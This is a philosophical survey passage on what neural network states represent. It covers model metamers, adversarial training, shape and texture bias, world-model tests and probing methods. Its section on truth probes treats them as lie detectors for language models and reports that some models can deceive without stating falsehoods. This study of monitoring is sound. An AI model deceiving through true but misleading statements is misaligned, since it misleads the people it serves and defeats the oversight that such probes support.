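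The filter account gives the same verdict, because the two programs sample different things. The views can disagree if the users change. Suppose the bank sells SmartCredit to an insurer, which feeds it the same kind of data but treats its output as a measure of how likely a customer is to crash a car. The training history still suggests that the output is about credit, but the new users take it to be about driving. Cappelen and Dever also propose choosing between theories of content partly by how much knowledge each would give the people interpreting the system. On that proposal, the answer might depend on whether the output predicts crashes. If it does not, the insurer is probably misreading a credit score.

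If users help determine a state's content, their practices may determine what subject the state is about. This dependence on readers differs from the one in usable information, where a reader's abilities determined how much detail a state represented.

### Detailed representation or idealised model

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that trained networks represent things in the world, since we can say what their inputs and outputs stand for. But he doubts that the parts in between stand for parts of the thing represented. He contrasts two kinds of scientific model. In a simple statistical formula, nearly every variable corresponds to something that somebody measured. A lattice gas simulates a fluid by moving points around a grid in discrete steps, and it reproduces the large-scale flow quite well even though real fluids have no such grid. Duede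 thinks we are justified in treating trained networks only as "highly idealized" models, like the lattice gas.

Duede mainly argues against the idea that each layer builds complex concepts out of simpler ones in the layer before, citing Buckner as an example of this view. A network applies one mathematical function after another, but Duede objects that this doesn't show that it combines concepts unless we already assume the early layers contain them. He compares a layer to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. Information about the orchard may survive in the photograph, but the photograph represents the painting. In the same way, each layer might represent only the layer before it.

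Duede also doubts the evidence from pictures that highlight which pixels most affected a network's answer. Networks often rely on accidental patterns, such as the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Duede argues that the highlights cannot reliably rule this out, so even highlights on an eagle's beak and eyes would not show that the network represents those features. He sees no reason to expect individual units to have definite meanings if every unit contributes to representing everything, because retraining the network or changing a few examples would then alter what each unit contributes.

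These arguments show that detailed representation needs evidence, but they do not rule it out. The wiring that Olah and colleagues traced, with separate pathways for dogs facing left and right, is better evidence than highlighted pixels because it shows how the network calculates the unit's activation. But it covers only a small part of one network, and Duede's standard for a detailed model is that we could interpret a large proportion of its units and weights. A network might contain some units with clear contents and still be a highly idealised model as a whole.

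Idealisation also differs from the coarseness that the filter account describes. Calling a scarlet wall red is accurate but less specific than it could be, whereas describing water as points moving around a grid is inaccurate, even if it helps predict how water flows. If some of a network's internal states are like the grid, they help it reach good answers without standing for anything in the world, so looking for the range of conditions that produces them will not tell us what they represent.

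## Finding what a network treats as the same

If an output's content is its cell, the most direct way to find it is to collect inputs that give the same output. Colour metamers are such inputs for the human eye. Researchers can read every activation in a network and search for other inputs that reproduce it. An input found this way is called a model metamer.

### Making a model metamer

The two-sensor filter for light shows how the search works. One sensor adds the strengths of bands 1 and 2, and the other adds those of bands 3 and 4, so the spectrum (3, 1, 2, 2) gives the output (4, 4). To find a metamer, we start from a random spectrum, such as (0, 2, 2, 4), which gives (2, 6). The first total is too low by 2 and both of its bands contribute equally, so we raise each by 1. The second total is too high by 2, so we lower each of its bands by 1. This gives the spectrum (1, 3, 1, 3), whose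 output is also (4, 4).

The new spectrum has the same two totals as the original, but band 2 is still stronger than band 1 by 2, and band 4 is still stronger than band 3 by 2, as in the random start. The search did not change these differences because they do not affect the output. The metamer therefore matches the original in the information the filter keeps, while the rest remains random.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this method on whole layers of trained networks. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activations, A, at one layer. They then ran an image of random noise through the same network, recorded its activations, A′, and measured the mismatch:

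‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The weights stayed fixed while a program adjusted the pixels in 24,000 small steps to reduce the mismatch. Later layers receive only what the matched layer passes on, so a close match at one layer carries over to every layer after it. Earlier layers may still respond quite differently to the two images.

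The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues needed a rule for when it was close enough. They compared a million random pairs of training images on three measures of similarity, and required each metamer to match its photograph better than the random pairs did. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same category.

### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues began with five networks (AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S) trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then added five trained on larger collections, including two vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models than to InceptionV1. They made metamers at several layers of each network. In ResNet50, for example, they matched seven layers, from the first convolution to the final category scores.

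The metamers came from 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of the 16 categories. There were 22 participants for the first five networks and 21 for the others.

People could recognise metamers from the early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Their accuracy fell as the matched layer got later, and at the latest layers it was close to chance (1 in 16). Many of these late-layer metamers looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as accurately as the original photographs. Two networks for identifying spoken words gave a similar result. Twenty listeners were asked to identify the middle word of a two-second clip from 793 possibilities, and the metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

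Feather and colleagues also tested four networks trained without labels to give similar activations to different crops of the same photograph. People did no better with these networks' late-layer metamers, so human labels did not cause people's difficulty.

In the test, people only had to put the metamer in the right category, and they usually could not. Requiring them to find it indistinguishable from its photograph would have been unfair, since people notice many things that a network trained on one task does not need to represent.

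### Which property the late layers sample

If the original photograph shows a bird and the metamer from a late layer looks like noise, then the cell of that layer's state, allowing for the approximate match, contains at least one image that nobody would call a bird. If X is the set of all possible images, the filter account implies that the state does not represent that there is a bird. It represents some unnamed property that birds share with certain patterns of noise.

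But X could instead be the set of photographs a camera might take. A camera pointed at the world will almost never produce one of these noise patterns. If that is because of how light and objects behave, and not luck, Dretske's definition may let us exclude the patterns, just as a mechanical stop let us exclude the numbers above 7. The same state could then carry the information that there is a bird. We cannot tell from the experiment which X to choose, but it shows that the content depends heavily on the choice.

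Networks that learned the same task also differ in which inputs they treat as the same. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across all the networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that its task does not require it to ignore, and that these differences vary between networks.

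These networks have the same task but different filters, whereas the two bird species had the same filter but different functions. The networks' final states would have the same contents under a theory that derives content from the task, but different contents under the filter account.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a way to reduce this variation. The search switches between several networks every few steps, so the final image must match the photograph in all of them. In filter terms, it must lie where their cells overlap. With a suitable search method, these images looked natural and were recognisable even when they matched late layers. This supports the view that the oddest members of a cell result from the particular network rather than the task.

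People might have these oddities too. Feather and colleagues could not test for them, because nobody can read a brain's activity well enough to run the same search on it. They doubt that such oddities are inevitable, since certain changes to a network's training or design reduced them. That reasoning is fair for recognition systems in general, but it is weak evidence about people. *MAME* (Sawayama and Kamao, 2025) takes a more direct approach, adjusting images according to whether a participant can tell them apart.

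Feather and colleagues also suggest that the brain may keep an object's identity and its pose as separate directions in the same pattern of activity, rather than merging inputs in this way, so that later stages can read either one. If so, people could recognise a bird in any pose without any state whose cell covers all the poses. That would be a problem for an account that identifies coarse content with merging. The hypothesis fits the evidence that some networks make pose easier to extract in their deepest layers.

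### What the search can miss

One metamer can show that a cell contains something unexpected, but we learn little from it about the rest of the cell, which also contains the original photograph. A search that starts from noise is likely to end at a noisy image, for the same reason that our random spectrum kept its random differences. When Feather and colleagues made the search favour smooth images, people recognised the metamers of a standard AlexNet more easily, though still much less easily than photographs. The search may not sample a cell evenly, so we cannot infer from these images how common noise is within it.

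Passing the test also proves little, since a network that copied its input would pass perfectly. Its only metamers would be the original photographs.

The approximate matching matters more for the strict filter account, which puts two images in different cells if their activations differ at all. The injectivity results suggest that exact matches may be rare or absent in some networks. The experiment does show that the rest of the network, with its current weights, assigned both images to the same category, but a later layer with different weights might amplify the small difference between them.

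### Patterns that people do not notice

An adversarial example is an image with a small change that people cannot see but that alters a network's answer. It is the opposite of the metamers described above, because people treat the original and changed images as the same and the network does not. Adversarial training creates such changes while the network is learning and trains the network to give the original answer anyway.

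Feather and colleagues tested five image networks trained in this way, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit did not come merely from practice on altered images. Metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs.

A network's resistance to adversarial changes did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial changes equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers. A network could improve its resistance without making its metamers more recognisable, or the reverse, because resistance requires it to treat images as the same when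 people do, while recognisable metamers require it to distinguish images that people distinguish.

Researchers still debate why adversarial training works. Feather and colleagues cite one position, from the 2019 paper *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* by Ilyas and colleagues. In this view, networks use patterns that help predict an object's category but that people do not notice. An adversarial change alters such a pattern without changing anything people can see.

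If this is right, we have another candidate for what the dog unit represents. Suppose that photographs of dogs nearly always contain a certain faint pattern, and that someone adds the pattern to a photograph of a clock. If the unit then becomes active, this is an error if it represents dogs, but not if it represents the pattern. As with dogs and fur, ordinary training would have rewarded detecting either one. Adversarial training gives us a reason to think the unit represents dogs, because it includes images where only one of the two is present and rewards the network for responding to whether there is a dog.

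### Sensitivity and invariance

Metamers are evidence about what a state ignores, and we need other evidence about what it responds to. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, measure the two separately. In their notation, r is the response, s is the property it may represent, and n is some other property:

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

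Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about s that the response removes. Invariance is the share of the response's remaining variation that n does not explain once we know s. Both run from 0 to 1.

We can apply these measures to our 100 photographs, where the unit was active for all 50 dogs and also for 10 fur rugs and coats. Its sensitivity to dogs is 0.61. But among the photographs without dogs, its activity depends entirely on whether there is fur, so its invariance to fur is 0. Among the photographs with fur, the unit is always active, so it carries no information about dogs. Someone who measured only its sensitivity to dogs could easily mistake it for a dog detector.

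Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment on how the brain represents ripe apples. If all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Using a variety that can be green when ripe would separate the two, but only a researcher who had thought of colour would do this. Searching for model metamers helps here because no one has to guess in advance what the network ignores.

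Dividing by the entropy of s also separates fur from pixels, which tied at 0.97 bits of mutual information. Fur has only 0.97 bits of entropy, so the unit's sensitivity to fur is 1. If the 100 photographs are all different, the exact pixels have 6.64 bits of entropy, so the unit's sensitivity to them is only 0.15. The measure gives higher scores to properties about as coarse as the response, whether they belong to the world or to the picture. For example, "having pixels that activate this unit" is a property of pictures that has only two values and also scores 1, so fur's higher score is not a reason to prefer a property of the world.

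Pohl and colleagues add two measures. Specificity is the same mutual information divided by the entropy of the response, which measures how much of the response's variation s explains. Functionality concerns whether the rest of the system uses the information, a causal question that cannot be answered from correlations.

### Shape or texture

An object's shape and surface texture are another pair of properties that usually occur together. A network could recognise an elephant by its outline or by its wrinkled skin. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two by making images in which they conflict, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for that image. Its next guesses were a lemur and a black swan, and it gave almost no probability to any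 kind of cat. People mostly went by shape in such images. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when it was trained on photographs repainted in different styles, which made texture a poor guide to the category.

This result was influential, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question what it shows. The "texture" in the images often included colour and pieces of outline. It also covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

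Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and various networks classified 800 images from 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

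| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet50 lost far more accuracy when Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape than when they reduced texture. They conclude that such networks mainly rely on local shape, and that the earlier experiment may have made this look like a preference for texture. CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text, was the network closest to people.

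The comparison is uneven, though, because by Burgert and colleagues' measures the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended heavily on texture might still do well with half of it. The shuffle also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no method removes one property completely without affecting the others.

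The two experiments also measure different things. The conflict experiment shows which property determines the network's answer when texture and shape disagree, and the suppression experiment shows how well the network recognises objects when one of them is weak. A network could label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin "elephant" and still recognise most cats by their outlines when their fur is blurred. Its "elephant" answer might then cover images with enough of either property. So the results may be compatible, and they count most against the claim that ordinary networks are simply texture detectors.

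In a further experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on different kinds of images. Networks that classified everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images were most sensitive to the loss of texture. This is what we would expect if training selects whichever differences help with the task, since a field or a housing estate may have no characteristic outline.

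A network that relies on shape can still have cells unlike ours. Feather and colleagues made metamers for two networks trained on the repainted photographs, and people found them as hard to recognise as those of standard networks. Even if "shape" correctly describes what such a network uses in ordinary photographs, its cells also include images in which people can see no such shape.

### Inputs that share an underlying state

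We can also start with a property of the world and test whether a network treats inputs that share it alike. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for models that predict sequences. In one example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it at position 2, so a model that tracks the position should treat them as equivalent.

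In the test, Vafa and colleagues give each position a random label of 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labelled sequences, and check how it labels new ones. They repeat this many times with different labels and calculate two scores. The first is high if sequences that end in the same position receive the same label, so a low score means that the model splits a state. The second is high if sequences that end in different positions do not consistently receive the same label, so a low score means that the model merges several states.

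On the line with five positions, every model's top-ranked next move was always legal, but test scores varied. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 for treating the same position alike and 0.92 for distinguishing different positions. A transformer, the type used in most language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on 20 million games of Othello, a board game played on 64 squares. The models received only lists of moves, and their top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time. But the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board in a new task.

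The models' errors suggest that they relied on which moves were legal rather than the exact board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and all the models were more likely to give two boards the same label if their legal moves matched. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

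The filter account describes this result well. The models seem to sort games by which moves are legal, a coarser property than the full position, and training to predict the next move did little to make them sort more finely. The rules of the game explain why the boards in one cell belong together, as mouth movements did for the different sounds of "b". If we looked only at how the pieces were arranged, those boards might seem to have nothing in common.

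### Planets without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets very accurately from geometric patterns, but explaining those paths and solving other problems about force and motion required Isaac Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn those laws.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict what came next. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. In Newton's theory, the relevant state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When they trained the model further on simple functions of that state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

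They then trained it to predict the force between each planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the true state as its input did recover Newton's law.

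Some of this failure may come from information missing from the orbits. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its positions carry very little information about that mass, which is one of the two in the formula. Training a filter to predict positions would not reward keeping this information even if the positions contained it. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas omitted distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model did not apply a single law of gravity when it learned the new task.

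The test used by Vafa and colleagues changes a model's weights by training it further on a few examples, so it measures what the model learns easily from them. It is weaker evidence about what the model's states represented before this training, because a model might contain information that further training fails to exploit. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because researchers may be able to read several different properties from the same activations, and reading them does not show which one the model relies on.

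*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* defends the opposite approach, judging whether a network has a world model by its internal state rather than its performance. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses from a lookup table, but it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game. On the paper's definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal state gives a simplified description of the world, as a robot vacuum cleaner's state might give its place on a floor plan. A network could meet this definition and still fail Vafa and colleagues' test. For example, its activations might contain a readable copy of the Othello board even though it learns new tasks as if only the legal moves mattered.

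## What a probe on the activations shows

Researchers usually use a probe to look for a readable copy of the Othello board in a network's activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a layer of an image network carries information about dogs. We run several thousand photographs through the network, record the layer's activations for each one, and label each photograph "dog" or "no dog". The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total s into a probability:

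P(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A program adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. We then score the probe on photographs held out from training, because a probe can do well on its training photographs by memorising them.

Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations a₁ and a₂, and training the probe gives the total s = 2a₁ − a₂ − 1. The table shows the results for five held-out photographs.

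| Photograph | a₁ | a₂ | s | P(dog) | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | dog (right) |
| Teapot | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | no dog (right) |
| Terrier | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | dog (right) |
| Fur rug | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | dog (wrong) |
| Bicycle | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.27 | no dog (right) |

The probe classifies 80% of the photographs correctly. Always answering "no dog" would have scored 60%, so using the activations raised accuracy by 20 percentage points.

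### What a successful probe establishes

We can also express the result in bits. Without the activations, the uncertainty about whether one of these photographs shows a dog is 0.97 bits. The probe's average surprisal for the right answers is 0.75 bits. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that the difference is a minimum for the mutual information, because no probe's average surprisal can be lower than the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The layer therefore shares at least 0.22 bits of information with the presence of a dog. Five photographs are too few for us to trust that figure, but real studies use thousands.

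A probe's success is direct evidence that the activations carry information, which is what matters on an information account of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such accounts explain why probes are relevant to representation. They add that if representing were just carrying information, there would be no special barrier to language models representing the world. However, Dretske's definition requires a state that guarantees a dog is present, and a probe that is right 80% of the time does not show that there is such a state.

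Testing the probe on held-out photographs helps somewhat to rule out coincidence, since a chance pattern in the training set is unlikely to recur in new examples. But the held-out photographs usually come from the same collection, so they may not show whether the probe detects dogs or fur any better than the training photographs did.

Because a network's activations may preserve nearly everything about its input, a sufficiently powerful probe could decode almost anything from them. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, which measure usable information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt, where you can follow any clues a child can, but perhaps not all the clues a clever friend can. Likewise, if a small linear probe can decode a property, the rest of a large network could use it too.

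### Decodable but not needed

A network can contain information that it does not use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on rows of 32 zeros and ones. Among other things, each network had to report the value of one particular input. Before training, when the weights were still random, a linear probe could read that value from the layer before the output with at least 98% accuracy. The information had survived the random mixing, but nothing had selected it and the network was not yet using it.

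A probe may also learn the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train a probe to predict these labels. Suppose a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 95% accuracy, but also gets 90% on the arbitrary labels. It can evidently memorise which word goes with which label, so its success with nouns and verbs is weak evidence of how the network organises language. If it scored only 40% on the arbitrary labels, the 95% would be much better evidence.

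Control tasks do not test whether the network needs the property. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encoded properties that their tasks did not require. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, an image network trained only to categorise objects. A linear probe could read an object's pose from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output layers. The early layers had therefore made pose easier to read, although the network never had to output it. Pose might be a step towards the category, much as InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately before combining them. It might instead be a by-product, and the probe would score the same either way.

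*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a property becomes linearly decodable from a network's activations from the claim that later calculations use it to produce the output. Probing alone can establish only the first, and even that finding may hold for one model, layer or dataset and fail for another.

Researchers have improved their methods in response. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a layer adds to a baseline. For example, if the baseline is the network's input, a later layer counts as adding information only if a probe given both does better than a probe given the input alone. Good practice now requires many experiments with several measures, and *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) introduced Probe-Ably, a tool to make these easier to run. Harding recommends training several probes and preferring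 the smallest that succeeds. Increasingly, researchers also change the activations to see whether the output changes.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more powerful probe might still succeed. Research on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of Othello moves, shows how easily a probe can miss information that is there. As Yetman recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried in 2023 to decode whether each square was black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe could decode whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move.

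The two descriptions contain the same information if we know whose turn it is. But converting between them takes an either-or calculation, because a piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. The linear reader of units a and b failed on the same kind of calculation earlier. The network did encode the board, but the first linear probes failed because the researchers had described it in terms that did not match the network's format.

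In principle, a system can use a property systematically without storing it in a form that any simple probe could find. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data. Each step takes in encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result, which is correct once decrypted. Designers choose the format so that outsiders cannot read it. Nobody suggests that ordinary training produces anything so extreme, and such calculations are too slow for many practical uses.

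### Probes for truth

Researchers are particularly interested in truth probes because they might reveal when a language model's output conflicts with its internal states. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations for true and false statements, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". The probes did fairly well on subjects outside their training data, which suggested that they were detecting something general.

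Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on three late layers of LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. They tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
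|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the unnegated versions of the test statements and about 550 negations from the other subject, but even this did not help much. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a property that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

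A probe unaffected by the word "not" would get the negated facts wrong whenever it got the originals right, so its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 18%. The actual scores are between 18% and 50%, which suggests that negation had some effect on the probes' answers, but far too little to make them accurate.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that more data would not completely solve the problem. To train a probe, researchers need statements that they can confidently label as true or false, so they leave out disputed and ambiguous ones. Among the remaining statements, being true nearly coincides with being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to check online, or being accepted by scientists. If some labels are wrong because the researchers share a common misconception, a probe for "commonly believed" may score higher than a probe for truth.

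Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities, p and q, that keep the following score low:

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first part is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues often reported accuracy above 80%. But a probe can also get a perfect score by giving 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this in two of their three layers. In the last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to the original statements and 0.035 to the negations, and its accuracy was only 55%. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations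 to prevent this, but the rescaling did not work in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests.

Better rescaling might fix that fault, but it would not make the method find truth, because consistency rules out only some other properties, and far too few. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both also add up to 1.

Yetman accepts that a probe may find a correlate of the property we wanted, but thinks we still learn something. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the brain's cortex, respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but later areas process their activity as information about objects. Similarly, a language model might use a state as information about truth even if that state correlates most directly with something else.

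This reply works better for some correlates than for others. A state that ignored "not" could serve as information about truth only if a later part of the model reversed it for negated sentences. But the probes also failed on negations at LLaMA's last layer, and no later layer exists to reverse the state. The model might still encode the correct truth value elsewhere in its activations, but that would not make the state these probes found a representation of truth.

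A later paper, *Truth is Universal*, addresses the failure on negations and reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy. This suggests that the models had the information needed to handle negations and the earlier probes failed to extract it. Better classifiers can't as easily rule out that a probe detects "true and commonly believed" rather than "true", because a test set whose labels everyone accepts can't distinguish the two.

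Even a perfect truth probe would not detect all deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some openly available models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. Similarly, a person who has eaten the last biscuit might mislead someone by truthfully saying that the dog was alone in the kitchen all morning. A probe that correctly identified this statement as true would not flag the deception.

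### Equal importance, unequal size

A probe tests for one property that a researcher has specified. Other methods find the largest patterns in the activations, so researchers don't have to guess what the network represents. But these methods rely on the assumption that important properties produce large patterns.

Lampinen and colleagues tested that assumption with the networks that received rows of 32 zeros and ones. One output gave the "easy" feature, the value of a single input, and the other gave the "hard" feature, whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. By the end of training, the networks got both features right on every new example. Each feature was the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the two mattered equally to the output.

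In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations from one input to the next, while the hard feature accounted for only about 5%.

A layer with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose each feature is present half the time, the first unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. The average squares are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variation. But the state carries exactly 1 bit about each feature, and a later layer that checks whether each unit is above or below zero will get both right. The size of a pattern is therefore a poor guide to how much information it carries.

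Principal component analysis, a common method for simplifying activations, finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Along the first two directions in the trained networks, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature made almost no difference to where an input fell. Anyone who looked only at these two directions would think the network did something much simpler than it did.

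Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in another. By this measure, networks that computed both features closely resembled networks that computed only the easy one, and differed greatly from networks that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained only on the same hard task did not look very similar to each other. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this may affect comparisons between AI models and brains, since two systems could appear to match just because they share the easiest features.

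Single units had the same bias. Even units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one. If we labelled each unit by what it responded to most, as people often do when they call units dog detectors or curve detectors, we could miss the hard feature altogether.

Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another part is that a complicated feature can be calculated in several ways. A network could work out whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking for "at least one, but not both". It could also check for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, so the variation related to the feature may be spread over several patterns. In networks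 that had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared when the analysis allowed for all such patterns.

The bias has no simple correction, because it does not always favour the easiest feature. Two types of image network learned to report the colour, texture and shape of objects, and both learned colour most easily. Colour took up the largest share of the activations in the plainer type, but shape did in ResNets. We also cannot treat every small pattern as important, because most of those in these networks have no effect on the output.

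A linear probe for the hard feature would have found it easily, since the network's last layer is linear and decodes the feature perfectly. Probes avoid this bias, but only if someone thinks to test for the right property.

### Harding's tests for representation

Levinstein and Herrmann describe a person who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. Whenever the uncle says a price will rise, the person predicts a fall. The predictions are excellent and rely entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. He still buys shares based on his own forecasts. Similarly, a truth probe could extract correct answers from a language model's states even if the model uses those states differently.

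Harding proposes three criteria, each with its own test, to exclude such cases. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it should carry information about the property, the system should use that information to perform its task, and the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property.

We test whether activations carry information by checking whether a probe succeeds on held-out inputs. Harding points out that a single activation carries no information by itself, for the same reason that we can't learn anything from a single word in an unknown code. We need the pattern of activations across many inputs and a way to decode it. A filter account has the same requirement, since we can't find an output's cell without knowing what the filter does with other inputs.

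To test whether the model uses information about a property, we change the activations so that probes become less certain about that property but give about the same answers about others. If the model was using the information, its performance should get worse in a predictable way. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was", we have probably disturbed information about tense.

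To test for misrepresentation, we can start with a mistake the model makes. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We can change the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again without changing other properties. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, that is evidence that the original activations misrepresented the word.

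Harding acknowledges that these tests are idealised. We cannot try every probe that might resemble how the network reads its own activations, or check that every other property stays the same. We can only try several probes and control for the properties that seem most likely to matter, so the evidence is always a matter of degree.

The third test also depends on the task, because a change counts as an improvement only relative to a task. Harding stipulates the task rather than trying to derive it from the system's history. This makes error testable but leaves open which task is right.

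Yetman would drop the requirement of misrepresentation and avoid tying representation to a particular task. On his account, a state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that correct representations need not explain success. Someone holding an accurate map upside down could navigate badly, and a driver who stayed on the motorways could navigate well with a map that was right only about those roads.

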